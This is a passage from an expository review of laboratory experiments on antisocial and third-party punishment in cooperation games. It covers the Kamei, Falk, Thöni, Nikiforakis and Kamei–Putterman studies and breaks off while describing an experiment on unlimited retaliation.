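Third-party punishment removes still more motives, because the target's choice neither helped nor hurt the punisher. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, studied it among 516 participants at universities in Newcastle, England, and Sonipat, India. They used a prisoner's dilemma instead of a public goods game. Two players each had 40 points and could send 16 to the other, and the experimenters tripled any points sent. If both cooperated by sending, each ended with 72 points, and if neither did, each kept 40. If only one cooperated, that player ended with 24 and the other with 88.

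A third party with 60 points then decided how much to punish the players in each possible outcome, at a ratio of 1:3. Groups had either one third party or three. In a final treatment, three third parties could also punish one another for how they had punished the players. Everyone played once. Kamei and colleagues call any punishment of a cooperator antisocial, because a third party makes no contribution to compare with the target's.

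Third parties in both countries punished most often when a player had exploited a cooperator. When only one third party was present, 83 per cent of the 23 in Newcastle punished the exploiter, compared with 37 per cent of the 19 in Sonipat. The next table shows how punishment changed the players' incentives by giving the average number of points a player would have been left with if her partner cooperated.

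| Punishment available | Newcastle: cooperating | Newcastle: defecting | Sonipat: cooperating | Sonipat: defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 88 | 72 | 88 |
| One third party | 70.4 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| Three third parties | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| Three, who could also punish each other | 64.4 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 71.5 |

A single third party did not make defection unprofitable in either country. With three, cooperating and defecting paid about the same. When the third parties could also punish one another, cooperating with a cooperator paid significantly more than defecting against one in Newcastle, but significantly less in Sonipat.

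Participants in Newcastle and Sonipat differed mainly in how heavily they punished defectors. In the final treatment, a defector with a cooperating partner lost about 30 points to punishment in Newcastle and 16.5 in Sonipat. Mutual cooperators lost about the same in both places, 7.6 and 8.1 points. A population can thus have trouble enforcing norms without being unusually hostile to people who cooperate. In the sixteen cities, by contrast, participant pools had punished free riders similarly but differed greatly in how they punished cooperators.

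Cooperators also lost more points when there were more third parties. In Sonipat, no lone third party punished a player when both players had cooperated, but with three third parties, each mutual cooperator lost 5 points on average. In Newcastle, individual third parties punished exploiters less when others were present, presumably leaving some of the cost of punishing to them. Individuals in Sonipat did not punish less when others were present, but they had punished little even when alone.

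### Punishing other punishers

In the treatment with second-order punishment, each third party saw 30 combinations of what the players and the other third parties might have done, and decided whether to punish the other third parties. One or two were real, and the computer constructed the rest. The table shows how often a third party punished another whose behaviour had been less favourable to cooperation than her own.

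| What the other third party had done | Newcastle | Sonipat |
|---|---|---|
| Punished an exploiting defector less than she had | 55% | 61% |
| Punished a mutual cooperator more than she had | 48% | 26% |
| Punished an exploited cooperator more than she had | 45% | 30% |

Participants in both Newcastle and Sonipat were willing to punish someone for being too lenient with an exploiter, but those in Newcastle were much more willing to punish someone for punishing a cooperator. Kamei and colleagues found that third parties in Sonipat who had punished cooperators did not receive significantly more second-order punishment than other third parties, so cooperators there could expect little protection from antisocial punishers.

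Second-order punishment therefore strengthened prosocial punishment in Newcastle, where individual third parties with this option punished exploiters about as hard as a lone third party did. It did not make the players more cooperative. The cooperation rate in Newcastle was 63 per cent with second-order punishment, 81 per cent with three third parties but no second-order punishment, and 67 per cent with one third party. None of these differences is significant. The players made only one decision and could not learn from the results, so the changed incentives might have had more effect over several rounds.

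Kamei and colleagues chose Britain and India because their kinship systems differed historically. People in historically close-knit kinship systems may be less willing to intervene on behalf of strangers. The results fit this idea, but a comparison of two universities cannot test it, since their students also differ in many other respects. The researchers say the causes remain unclear.

### Insiders and outsiders

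Herrmann and colleagues suggested that people in collectivist societies might treat the other players as outsiders. If so, people should punish antisocially less when they know those around them. The Russian data support this only in part. Older villagers knew 43 per cent of the other people in their session on average, compared with 3 per cent for older city dwellers, and they did punish antisocially less. But younger villagers also knew more people than younger city dwellers did (25 per cent against 9), and they punished antisocially nearly twice as much. This is a weak test, because participants did not know who in the room was in their group.

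Experiments that tell punishers which group the other players come from are more informative. In *Parochial altruism in humans* (2006), Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr ran a third-party game with members of two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. One player decided how to split money with a second, and a third could pay to punish the first. Third parties punished selfish splits much more when the victim came from their own group, whichever group the offender belonged to. Offenders also expected leniency from a punisher from their own group, and they shared less when they faced one.

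This favouritism towards insiders consists mainly of protecting them when they are victims. It would lead people to neglect outsiders who have been wronged, but it gives them no reason to punish outsiders who have behaved well. The weak punishment of exploiters in Sonipat could be an example of this neglect, since everyone there dealt with anonymous strangers.

Members of indigenous groups have much in common besides group membership, so differences in how they treat each other may have many causes. Goette, Huffman and Meier avoided this problem by studying trainee officers whom the Swiss Army had randomly assigned to platoons. In a prisoner's dilemma with third-party punishment, the trainees cooperated more with members of their own platoon and were more willing to punish on their behalf. They did not punish outsiders vindictively. *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions* (2012),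 by the same researchers, compares the platoons with minimal groups, which experimenters create by giving people arbitrary labels. Participants cooperated more with their own group in both settings, but the difference was larger in the platoons. Punishment was qualitatively different in the two settings, so experiments with arbitrary labels may be misleading about how real groups enforce norms.

A related experiment by the same three economists and Matthias Sutter, *Competition Between Organizational Groups* (2012), did produce hostility towards outsiders. When the experimenters introduced cues of competition between groups, participants punished both cooperators and defectors in the other group harder, so rivalry can lead people to punish those who cooperate. But the sixteen-city experiment had no rival groups, and each player was grouped with anonymous students from her own city. Rivalry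 could explain the antisocial punishment in Athens or Muscat only if players there saw members of their own group as competitors.

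## Experiments on why people punish cooperators

Herrmann and colleagues proposed several motives for antisocial punishment, including rivalry, but most of them cannot be told apart in the sixteen-city data. To separate them, experimenters change something that should matter for one motive but not the others, such as the price of punishing or the number of cooperators.

### Getting ahead

A player who punishes to improve her position relative to the target should stop when punishing makes both of them lose the same amount, because the gap between them doesn't change. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, tested this prediction with students in Zurich, using a one-shot, three-player prisoner's dilemma instead of a public goods game. Each player earned 36 tokens if all three cooperated and 20 if all three defected. If their choices differed, each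 defector earned 20 tokens more than each cooperator.

In the cheap treatment, with 120 participants, a token spent on punishment took 3.33 tokens from a cooperator or 2.5 from a defector. In the expensive treatment, with 93 participants, a token spent on punishment took 1 token from either. Players decided in advance how they would punish the other two players for each possible combination of those players' choices. The table shows the percentage who punished.

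| Who punished whom | Cheap treatment | Expensive treatment (1:1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punished defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators punished cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors punished defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors punished cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

When it cost one token to remove one token, none of the 46 defectors punished a cooperator. A general reluctance to pay more does not explain this, because cooperators still punished defectors. Those cooperators spent about two and a half times as much as in the cheap treatment to take a similar amount from a defector, an average of 8.0 tokens compared with 8.3. Falk and colleagues conclude that defectors punished to widen the gap between their own earnings and the target's.

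The 34 per cent figure may be too high. In a control treatment at the cheap ratio, a separate set of 102 participants saw what the other players had actually done before deciding whether to punish, and 17 per cent of the 23 defectors among them punished a cooperator.

Egas and Riedl got a different result in an experiment published in 2008, in which Dutch speakers around the world played a repeated public goods game and the price of punishment varied between treatments. According to Sylwester and colleagues, antisocial punishment made up 28 per cent of all acts of punishment when one token spent removed three, and 22.3 and 18.5 per cent in two treatments where punisher and target lost the same amount. It still made up 13 per cent when the punisher had to spend three tokens to remove one. A player who punishes at that price loses more than her target, so she cannot be trying to get ahead.

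The results conflict less than they seem to. The Zurich figures are counts of people, while the Dutch figures are counts of acts, so a few persistent punishers could account for the 13 per cent. With only 46 defectors, a count of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. The Zurich game was played once and offered only two choices, so participants could not use punishment to avenge earlier punishment or to make a contributor give more. In a repeated public goods game, people may be willing to pay a lot to do either.

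Antisocial punishment was also sensitive to price in the Dutch experiment. There were about 39 antisocial acts for every 100 other acts of punishment when punishing was cheapest, and about 15 when it was most expensive. The wish to get ahead could explain much of that difference, but not the antisocial acts that remained when punishing was most expensive.

In an American experiment, Carpenter (2007) varied the ratio from 1:4 to 4:1. Free riders who punished cooperators did not respond to the price, but free riders who punished other free riders responded strongly. In another American experiment, Anderson and Putterman (2006) found a little antisocial punishment even at high prices. Sylwester and colleagues reviewed all four studies and consider antisocial punishment more price-sensitive than prosocial punishment overall, but they call the findings mixed.

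### Ahead of one person or ahead of the group

Thöni (2013) points out in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment* that, in the standard design, a player who spends one token on a punishment point gains two tokens relative to her target but loses one relative to each of the other two group members. If she cares equally about all three comparisons, the gain and the losses cancel out.

The same calculation works for a group of any size. If a punisher spends one token to remove *k* tokens from one member of a group of *n*, the punisher's total lead over the other members changes by *k* + 1 − *n*. The next table applies this formula to experiments described so far.

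| Experiment | Group size | Tokens removed per token spent | Change in total lead | Antisocial punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, cheap treatment, cooperator as target | 3 | 3.33 | +1.33 | 34% of defectors |
| One-shot games around Kursk | 3 | 3 | +1 | Common |
| Sixteen cities | 4 | 3 | 0 | Rare to very common |
| United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey | 4 | 2 | −1 | Very little |
| Zurich, expensive treatment | 3 | 1 | −1 | None |

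Antisocial punishment was common in the two cases where it improved a player's overall standing and nearly absent in the two where it lowered that standing. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that Weber and colleagues found little antisocial punishment in Turkey partly because their punishment points did less damage. In the sixteen cities, players could improve their standing only relative to one particular person, so the wish to get ahead can explain the punishment in Athens or Muscat only if many players there singled out a rival and ignored the rest of the group.

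People sometimes use punishment to end up with more money than the person they punish. Houser and Xiao (2010) let participants punish someone who had divided a sum of money between them. Punishing cost $1, however large the deduction, so the punisher could choose the exact difference between their final earnings. Two thirds of the punishments took away more than was needed to make those earnings equal. However, these participants were punishing someone for a division they disliked, which is different from punishing someone who has been generous.

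### Reducing inequality

Instead of wanting to be ahead, players might dislike inequality itself. The best-known model of this motive is one that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In their model, a player's satisfaction with an outcome is:

**own earnings − α × average amount by which others are ahead − β × average amount by which others are behind**

The averages include all other group members, and a member who is not ahead (or not behind) counts as zero. Being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. The parameter β is also below 1, so nobody would throw away her own money just to avoid being ahead.

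At first sight, such a player would never punish antisocially. Before anyone punishes, a group member who contributed more than she did has fewer tokens than she has, and one who contributed the same amount has the same number. At a ratio of 1:3, she spends one token to take three from the target, which lowers the target's earnings by two tokens relative to hers.

Thöni found an exception. Suppose that in a group of three with an MPCR of 0.5, two players contribute 20 tokens each and one contributes nothing. One of the contributors strongly dislikes earning less than others (α = 4), and nobody else is willing to punish.

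| Player | Earnings before punishment | After she takes 30 from the free rider | After she takes 40 from the free rider and 20 from the other contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The punisher | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| The other contributor | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The free rider | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| The punisher's satisfaction | −20 | −10 | 0 |

If she punishes only the free rider, she catches up with him but falls behind the other contributor, who paid nothing towards the punishment. She prefers to reduce everyone's payoff to zero. Because the other contributor is a second-order free rider, many people would recognise the logic of this kind of antisocial punishment, even if few would take it so far.

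The model therefore allows antisocial punishment only when the punisher is not among the group's top earners and is punishing someone richer. Thöni checked these conditions in the data from Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, where 120 people each made punishment decisions in six rounds. They punished antisocially on 105 occasions, and on 79 of these they did not punish any free rider. Top earners took an average of 1.60 tokens from each player who had earned the same or less, while other players took 0.43.

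The sixteen-city data support the same conclusion. About 75 per cent of antisocial punishment was not accompanied by any punishment of a free rider, and the share ranged from 58 per cent in Riyadh to 93 per cent in Boston. In Athens, top earners took 4.03 tokens on average from people who had contributed as much or more, while other players took 0.86. Inequality aversion could account for at most about a quarter of antisocial punishment, and probably less.

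Inequality aversion is more likely to explain why people punish free riders, since free riders are usually the richest members of a group, but even there the evidence is mixed. Most cooperators in the Zurich experiment punished defectors at a 1:1 ratio, which could not reduce the gap between them. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, tested the motive directly with 320 participants in Nice, who played a one-shot public goods game in groups of four.

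In some groups everyone started with 240 units, while in others the four members started with 43, 146, 251 and 520. After the contributions, half the groups went through a redistribution stage that taxed everyone's earnings and shared out the proceeds equally. Players could then punish others, and each unit they spent reduced the target's earnings by three. If players punish free riders because they dislike inequality, they should punish less after the tax has reduced it.

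Neither the tax nor the starting inequality significantly changed how much players punished people who had contributed less than the group average. Participants who had shown more concern for equality when choosing how to divide money in an earlier task did not punish these low contributors more either. In an unplanned analysis, Andersson and colleagues found one sign that concern for equality motivated punishment. When members had started with unequal amounts and paid no tax, low contributors received about 3.1 more punishment points for every 100 extra units they earned. With the tax, the increase was 0.7 and not significant.

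The Nice experiment did not test punishment of cooperators. But if a motive is hard to detect when people punish rich free riders, it is unlikely to explain why they punish poorer contributors.

### Enforcing conformity

Some people may punish whoever behaves unusually. They would punish free riders where most people contribute, and contributors where most people free ride. This could explain why students punished cooperators most in the cities where cooperation was lowest.

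Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, tested the idea by varying how many partners cooperated. In two online experiments, with 544 and 495 participants, each person played 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. The partners were computer programs shown as photographs of people. For half the participants, 60 per cent of the partners cooperated, and for the rest 40 per cent did. Participants read beforehand whether most partners would cooperate or defect. They had to give up only 1 point to remove 10 from a partner.

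The researchers measured how often defectors punished cooperating partners beyond a baseline rate, which they estimated from rounds in which both players had cooperated. This excluded punishment unrelated to the partner's choice. If people punish to enforce conformity, defectors should punish cooperators more where most partners defect. In both experiments, they did so slightly more where most partners cooperated. People did punish defectors more where cooperation was common, as the conformity account predicts. But cooperators punished defectors in a mostly cooperative population far more often than defectors punished cooperators in a mostly uncooperative one. If people punished only to enforce conformity, the two rates would be equal.

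The second experiment also bears on revenge. The partners never punished anyone, so participants had no punishment to avenge or expect, but they still punished cooperators.

Philippsen and colleagues suggest that defecting is more embarrassing when most people cooperate, and that defectors respond by punishing the cooperators who make them look bad. A simpler possibility is that people who defect even when most partners cooperate are more hostile on average. The measure covers only rounds in which the participant defected, and in the first experiment participants defected in 30 per cent of rounds when most partners cooperated, compared with 44 per cent when most defected.

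Either way, the result makes it less likely that low cooperation in a city causes antisocial punishment by making contributors look odd. This could still happen within groups, because a majority of 60 per cent is a weak norm and a participant who meets one partner at a time never sees one person stand out from the rest. Most of the evidence that people punish nonconformity comes from public goods games. For example, the reanalysis by Eriksson and colleagues found that players in the sixteen cities punished people at their group's median less often than people above or below it.

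### Resentment of generous people

If people resent those who make everyone else look stingy, they should punish the most generous group member more than the moderately generous ones, even when punishing gains them nothing.

In a 2010 study by Parks and Stone, American participants voted on whom to expel from their group. Sylwester and colleagues report that participants wanted to remove the most selfish members, but also members who gave a lot to the public good and used little of it. Expelling such a generous member deprives the group of her contributions, so their reasons can hardly have been financial. Parks and Stone argued that people disliked the comparison and did not want to live up to such a high standard. Because participants voted rather than buying punishment points, the study does not show how much they would have paid to expel her.

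Pleasant and Barclay (2018), in *Why Hate the Good Guy?*, proposed a more calculating version of the same motive. People prefer generous partners, so anyone who hopes to be chosen has a reason to discourage rivals from being generous. In their public goods game with punishment, there was more antisocial punishment when participants were competing to be chosen for a later game based on trust than when no later game followed. Nobody chooses a partner in the standard design, so this motive could operate there only if people bring the habit with them from daily life.

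Kuběna and colleagues looked for resentment in groups of twelve, because in groups of four it is hard to tell whether a punisher is aiming at the highest contributor or at high contributors in general. They reshuffled their 118 participants, mostly students in Prague, after each of six rounds with punishment. People who contributed more generally received less punishment, but within the top quarter of contributors, those who contributed more received more. A group's highest contributors received 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.16 for players between them and the median. In the 30 cases where someone had given far more than everybody else, that person received 0.47.

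These are small amounts, since the average player received about 1.6 points a round. The statistical tests also treat repeated decisions by the same people as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. But the pattern appeared in eight of the ten groups, and it fits resentment better than conformity. The least-punished contribution ranked about ninth out of twelve, counting from the lowest, whereas a group that enforced typical behaviour would have punished contributions near the middle least.

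The wish to get ahead does not explain the pattern either. Kuběna and colleagues used Fehr and Gächter's original rules, under which each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings. Because the highest contributors had earned the least, a point would, on average, have taken about one and a half times as much from the lowest contributor as from the highest, so anyone who wanted to get ahead would have punished low contributors.

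Twenty-five of the 118 players produced nearly all of this behaviour, and 15 of them punished a group's highest contributor at least once. They contributed less than other players, both with and without punishment. In 56 of their 150 rounds, however, they punished only low contributors, and in another 42 they punished both low and high ones. Kuběna and colleagues favour an explanation based on envy, in which people get more enjoyment from harming someone who is less like them, but they could not rule out blind revenge.

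Cheung's *New insights into conditional cooperation and punishment* provides evidence against resentment as a motive. Participants played a one-shot game in groups of three and stated how they would punish every possible combination of contributions. Some punished antisocially, but they very rarely punished people who had given more than they had. Their targets were mostly people who had given the same amount, whose generosity gave them no reason for resentment.

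Group size seems the more likely reason for the difference, because one person can stand out much further among twelve people than among three. Imagining a generous person may also provoke less resentment than meeting one, but in the Zurich experiment, defectors were if anything readier to punish cooperators when they decided in advance. Resentment of generosity is probably real but confined to a minority, and it accounts for only part of the punishment that is antisocial by the standard definition.

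### Pushing contributions higher

Punishing contributors to make them give more makes sense only if they can give more and the punisher either expects to benefit or wants the group to benefit.

Punishing cooperators for falling short of a high standard was impossible in the Zurich prisoner's dilemma, yet a third of defectors punished cooperators in the treatment where punishment was cheap. It was possible but rare in the twelve-player groups. Someone who sincerely held everyone to a high standard would punish all the low contributors, along with anyone above the median who fell short. Kuběna and colleagues found only five cases of this, all by players who had punished high contributors and spared lower ones in other rounds.

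In an experiment by Masclet and colleagues (2003), players in one condition could fine one another, while players in another could only send points that expressed disapproval and left everyone's earnings unchanged. Sylwester and colleagues report that players used both kinds of points against people who had contributed less than they had, but used only the fines against people who had contributed more. Players apparently wanted to reduce high contributors' earnings, since they could have used the disapproval points to tell them to give more.

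Punishing for this reason would also have been a poor investment in the sixteen cities. A punisher recovers the token she spends on a punishment point only if the target contributes 2.5 more tokens in total over later rounds, since each extra token returns 0.4 to her. Fu and Putterman estimate that below-average contributors who received an antisocial point gave 0.23 tokens more in the next round. Even if that increase were permanent, the punisher would need eleven rounds to recover her token, but the game lasted only ten. Above-average contributors gave less after receiving such a point. Players could not have known these figures, so some may have tried anyway, especially in the early rounds.

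### Confusion and destruction for its own sake

Participants who misunderstand the game or press the wrong key would spread their points over all targets and pay little attention to the price. The Zurich experiment suggests that such mistakes are rare when people have shown that they understand the rules. All participants had to answer test questions correctly before they began, and at a price of 1:1 only one person out of 93 punished anyone other than a defector who had let cooperators down. That person was a defector who punished another defector. A higher price would not have removed confusion. Confusion is harder to exclude as an explanation for the 13 per cent of punishment that was antisocial at Egas and Riedl's highest price.

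Confusion and spite can also lead to the same behavior. In an experiment by Saijo and Nakamura (1995), each token contributed returned 1.43 tokens to the contributor, so participants earned the most by contributing everything, yet many held back. The other members, who had not given up the token, would have gained even more from it than the contributor, and Saijo and Nakamura concluded that some people care more about their rank than their earnings. Kümmerli and colleagues (2010) found the same reluctance in a similar game and attributed part of it to imperfect play, though many of their participants also regarded the other members as competitors.

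Some people may simply like to destroy things. In two experiments, participants destroyed a partner's money even though they had been given no reason to be angry. In the Netherlands, participants who could do this without fear of retaliation did so in 40 per cent of decisions (Abbink and Sadrieh 2009). In a later experiment in Ukraine, participants destroyed money in about 11 per cent of cases when the partner could tell who was responsible, and in 25 per cent when the partner could not (Abbink and Herrmann 2011).

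Thöni thinks this desire to destroy money may explain some antisocial punishment, since much of it comes from top earners, who can punish without falling behind. Sylwester and colleagues are more cautious, because participants who can only destroy money or do nothing may destroy it just to have something to do. They also cite a finding by Page, Putterman and Garcia (2008) that free riders were less willing than cooperators to pay for information about what others had contributed. People who do not care whom they punish are unlikely to be acting out of resentment of generosity or a wish to enforce a norm.

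### Motives the standard design can separate

Experimenters can test inequality aversion with data from the standard design, because the model predicts who will punish whom. They can also test motives that depend on timing, since nobody can avenge earlier punishment in the first round or hope to raise later contributions by punishing in the last. When Thöni looked only at the final round in the sixteen cities, the pattern of antisocial punishment was much the same as across all rounds, so the hope of higher contributions cannot be its main cause.

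The desire to get ahead, resentment and a taste for destruction are much harder to tell apart. When punishers always pay one unit to take three from their target, every point they assign to a high contributor improves their position relative to that person, hurts someone generous and destroys money. They may also be taking blind revenge or striking pre-emptively. Experimenters have to change the price of punishment, replace fines with messages, or enlarge the group to separate these motives.

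Most experiments on why people punish cooperators used participants from western Europe or the United States, where antisocial punishment is relatively rare. If students in Athens, Muscat and Riyadh stopped punishing cooperators when each point they spent took only one point from the target, the high levels of antisocial punishment there would probably be due to competition for position. If they continued, revenge or resentment would be more plausible.

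## Experiments that change the rules of punishment

The rules of the game affect how easily people can punish cooperators, whatever their reasons, and what happens to the punishers afterwards. In the standard design, players may punish anyone but never learn who punished whom. Outside the laboratory, people often know who has punished them and can retaliate.

### Letting punished players strike back

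In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players retaliate. After players had contributed and had a first chance to punish, each learned how many punishment points she had received from each of the other three. She could then assign points in return, but only to people who had just punished her. Labels changed every round, so players could not track a particular person from one round to the next.

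An earlier version of the paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), describes sessions with 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. Sixty played ten rounds without punishment and ten with punishment and counter-punishment, in varying order. The other 24 took part in control sessions with the usual single punishment stage. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

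| | No punishment | Punishment and counter-punishment | Punishment only (controls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| Partners | 3.5 | 8.4 | 14.8 |

(The paper gives 3.8 rather than 5.0 for strangers who could counter-punish, but its three sessions of equal size averaged 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8.)

Contributions fell over the ten rounds even when players could punish. By the last round, 54 per cent of partners in the counter-punishment treatment gave nothing. The comparison with the controls somewhat exaggerates the harm. There was only one control session of twelve people for strangers and one for partners, and these participants gave more even without punishment (6.9 and 6.4 tokens).

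Players retaliated against 25 per cent of punishments among strangers and 30 per cent among partners, which was enough to discourage punishment. Players used only about one in eight of their opportunities to punish, significantly fewer than Fehr and Gächter's participants in Zurich, although they had more free riding to punish. In one group, three members gave 20 tokens in most of the early rounds while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three hardly punished him, and from the seventh round they cut their own contributions.

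Punishment also had less effect when players used it. Only about 30 per cent of punished players gave more in the next round, whereas most had done so in Zurich. Nikiforakis suggests that these players noticed how reluctant others were to punish and expected cooperation to collapse anyway. In the published version, too, groups earned less than they did without punishment. Nikiforakis attributes counter-punishment partly to a wish to return the harm and partly to strategy, since retaliating can discourage someone from punishing again.

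### Revenge and enforcement

Second-order punishment can serve purposes other than revenge. In *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) use the term "sanction enforcement" for punishing group members who let a free rider go unpunished or who punished a cooperator. They tried to separate its effects from those of revenge.

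In an experiment in Rennes, France, 120 students each played one of five versions of the game. Each version had six groups of four, which stayed together for 20 rounds under Fehr and Gächter's original punishment rules. In all but the baseline, players could punish again after learning something about the first stage of punishment. Any player could punish any other in this second stage, so these four versions differed only in what players knew.

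| What players learned about earlier punishment | Punishment stages | Average contribution | Points per player, first stage | Points per player, later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who punished whom | 1 | 15.5 | 1.51 | – |
| Who punished the others, but not who punished them | 2 | 16.2 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Only who punished them | 2 | 7.2 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Who punished whom | 2 | 10.6 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
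| Who punished whom | 5 | 9.9 | 1.62 | 2.49 |

Allowing revenge cut contributions by more than half when enforcement was impossible, and from 16.2 to 10.6 tokens when it was possible. Both drops were significant. Allowing enforcement raised contributions by 0.7 tokens when revenge was impossible and by 3.4 when it was possible, but neither increase was significant. Each version had only six groups, and group averages in the revenge-only version ranged from 2.2 to 16.0 tokens, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from enforcement.

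In the revenge-only version, players who received counter-punishment in the second stage assigned fewer punishment points in the next round. When players could see how much others had punished, those who had punished less than average received more points in the second stage and punished more in the next round. Enforcement therefore had some of its intended effect, but revenge discouraged punishers more than enforcement encouraged them.

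With five punishment stages, players lost about 41 per cent of their earnings from the contribution stage to punishment, not counting what they spent punishing others. Average earnings stayed below the 20 tokens each player would have kept if nobody had contributed or punished throughout. In one round, a player who had given 12 tokens assigned 5 punishment points to one who had given nothing. The free rider returned 1 point, the contributor answered with 3, the free rider with 2 and the contributor with another 2.

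Some players seem to have waited for the final stage, when nobody could respond. They assigned more points there than in any of the three earlier stages.

### Punishing people who punished cooperators

The experiments with counter-punishment mostly concern free riders who retaliate against their punishers. In *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2006) instead asked whether groups would restrain members who punished high contributors. Their 128 participants at Brown University played 18 rounds in fixed groups of four. After every third round, players saw how much each person had punished below-average, average and above-average contributors. They could then punish that person based on this record, but could not see what the person had contributed or which individuals she had punished.

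In one version, players saw and could punish only the members of their own group at this stage. In the other, they saw all 16 people in the session, without knowing which were in their group. The economists thought the second version might discourage revenge, because a player would have to spend money on several people to be sure of punishing the right one. The table compares both versions with the two American experiments that had only ordinary punishment. Amounts are in experimental dollars per player per round, and each player started a round with 10.

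| | Ordinary punishment, 10 rounds | Ordinary punishment, 20 rounds | Second-order, own group | Second-order, whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 6.9 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Cost of ordinary punishment | 1.64 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Cost of second-order punishment | – | – | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Earnings | 12.5 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

Cinyabuguma and colleagues reported in a 2004 working paper that, in the own-group version, each dollar a player had taken from above-average contributors was associated with 86 cents of second-order punishment in the new stage, compared with 29 cents for each dollar taken from below-average contributors. Players punished a group's highest contributor less as the game went on, and not at all in the last round. In the experiments with ordinary punishment, some players still punished the highest contributor in the last round.

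But participants who had been punished for free riding used the new stage against people who punished free riders. They did this less after the last round, when it could no longer influence anyone, so they were probably trying in part to deter future punishment. Punishment of low contributors also fell. Participants were now targeting cooperators in the new stage instead, which weakened the punishment that sustains contributions.

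In the working paper, the economists report a significant increase in earnings when they combine the two second-order versions. In the published article, they conclude that contributions and efficiency rose only slightly and not significantly. Since the games also differed in length and the comparison groups came from earlier experiments, the small gains in the table are weak evidence that second-order punishment makes groups better off. The evidence that it discourages perverse punishment is stronger, because the more second-order punishment players received for punishing high contributors, the less they punished high contributors afterwards.

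### What players know about the past

Kamei and Putterman suspected that letting players respond to punishment did harm only under certain rules. They ran eight versions of the game with 324 students at Brown University. The students played in groups of four that stayed together for 15 rounds, with the standard MPCR and punishment ratio.

In half of the versions, players' labels changed every round. If these players learned about punishment at all, they learned only who had punished them, and they could punish only those people in a second stage. In the other half, players kept the same label throughout. Except in the reference version, they saw everyone's punishment of everyone else and could punish anyone in a second stage. Some versions also showed how group members had contributed and punished in earlier rounds.

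| Labels | What players learned about punishment | Second punishment stage | Earlier rounds displayed | Contribution | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | Nothing | No | No | 14.5 | 26.6 |
| Changing | Who punished them | No | Last round only | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Changing | Who punished them | Yes | No | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Changing | Who punished them | Yes | Yes | 13.7 | 26.6 |
| Fixed | Nothing | No | No | 14.0 | 25.5 |
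| Fixed | Who punished whom | No | Yes | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| Fixed | Who punished whom | Yes | No | 14.9 | 26.4 |
| Fixed | Who punished whom | Yes | Yes | 18.3 | 29.5 |

Counter-punishment reduced contributions only in the version most like Nikiforakis's, in which players could strike back immediately and knew nothing about earlier rounds. Contributions there averaged 10.3 tokens, compared with 14.5 in the corresponding game without counter-punishment, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. The version with full information, a second stage and a display of earlier rounds raised contributions from 14.0 to 18.3 (p = 0.014). This increase is less conclusive than its p-value makes it look, because Kamei and Putterman compared six versions with a reference game, and more comparisons make it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance.

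The most and least cooperative versions did not differ significantly in the total amount of punishment, but they did differ in whom players retaliated against. A point of antisocial punishment drew about 15 times as much retaliation as a point of prosocial punishment in the most cooperative version, but only about 0.6 times as much in the least cooperative one. In the most cooperative version, cooperators were defending themselves, while free riders retaliated against fewer than 6 per cent of prosocial punishments. However, few groups had enough cases of both kinds to test the contrast properly.

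Kamei and Putterman think that seeing everyone's behaviour helped players recognise a shared view of whom it was legitimate to punish. Free riders may also have felt more ashamed when others could recognise them from round to round. The experiment measured neither effect. Third parties hardly ever intervened, so the most cooperative groups did not depend on them to punish people who punished cooperators. The possibility of such punishment could still have deterred people from punishing cooperators.

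The display of earlier rounds is the best-supported reason for the differences between versions, because two pairs of versions differ only in this feature. Adding it raised earnings from 23.5 to 26.6 tokens when players knew only who had punished them, and raised contributions from 14.9 to 18.3 when they knew who had punished whom. Both differences were significant at the 5 per cent level. The versions with full information also had fixed labels and allowed more people to respond, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these three features.

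Full information went with lower contributions in Rennes but not at Brown, perhaps partly because players kept the same labels from round to round only at Brown. Players in Rennes saw who had punished whom, but their labels changed before the next round, so the others could no longer identify someone who had punished a cooperator in the last stage. The two experiments also used different punishment rules and participants, and the drop in Rennes was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

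All of these experiments took place in England, France or the United States. Full information could have a different effect in a place like Athens, where more participants punished cooperators. If players learn what their group considers acceptable by seeing whom others punish, players in such a place might learn that punishing high contributors is normal.

### How long feuds can last

At Brown, players could punish at most twice before the next contributions. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, removed that limit. They assigned 120 students in Melbourne to groups of four for 30 rounds, with ten groups in each of three versions. One version had no punishment, and another had the standard single punishment stage. In the third, players kept fixed labels, saw who had punished whom, and could keep punishing until a stage passed without punishment or they had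 too little left to continue. Players in this version could retaliate, punish bystanders, or wait to see what others did.

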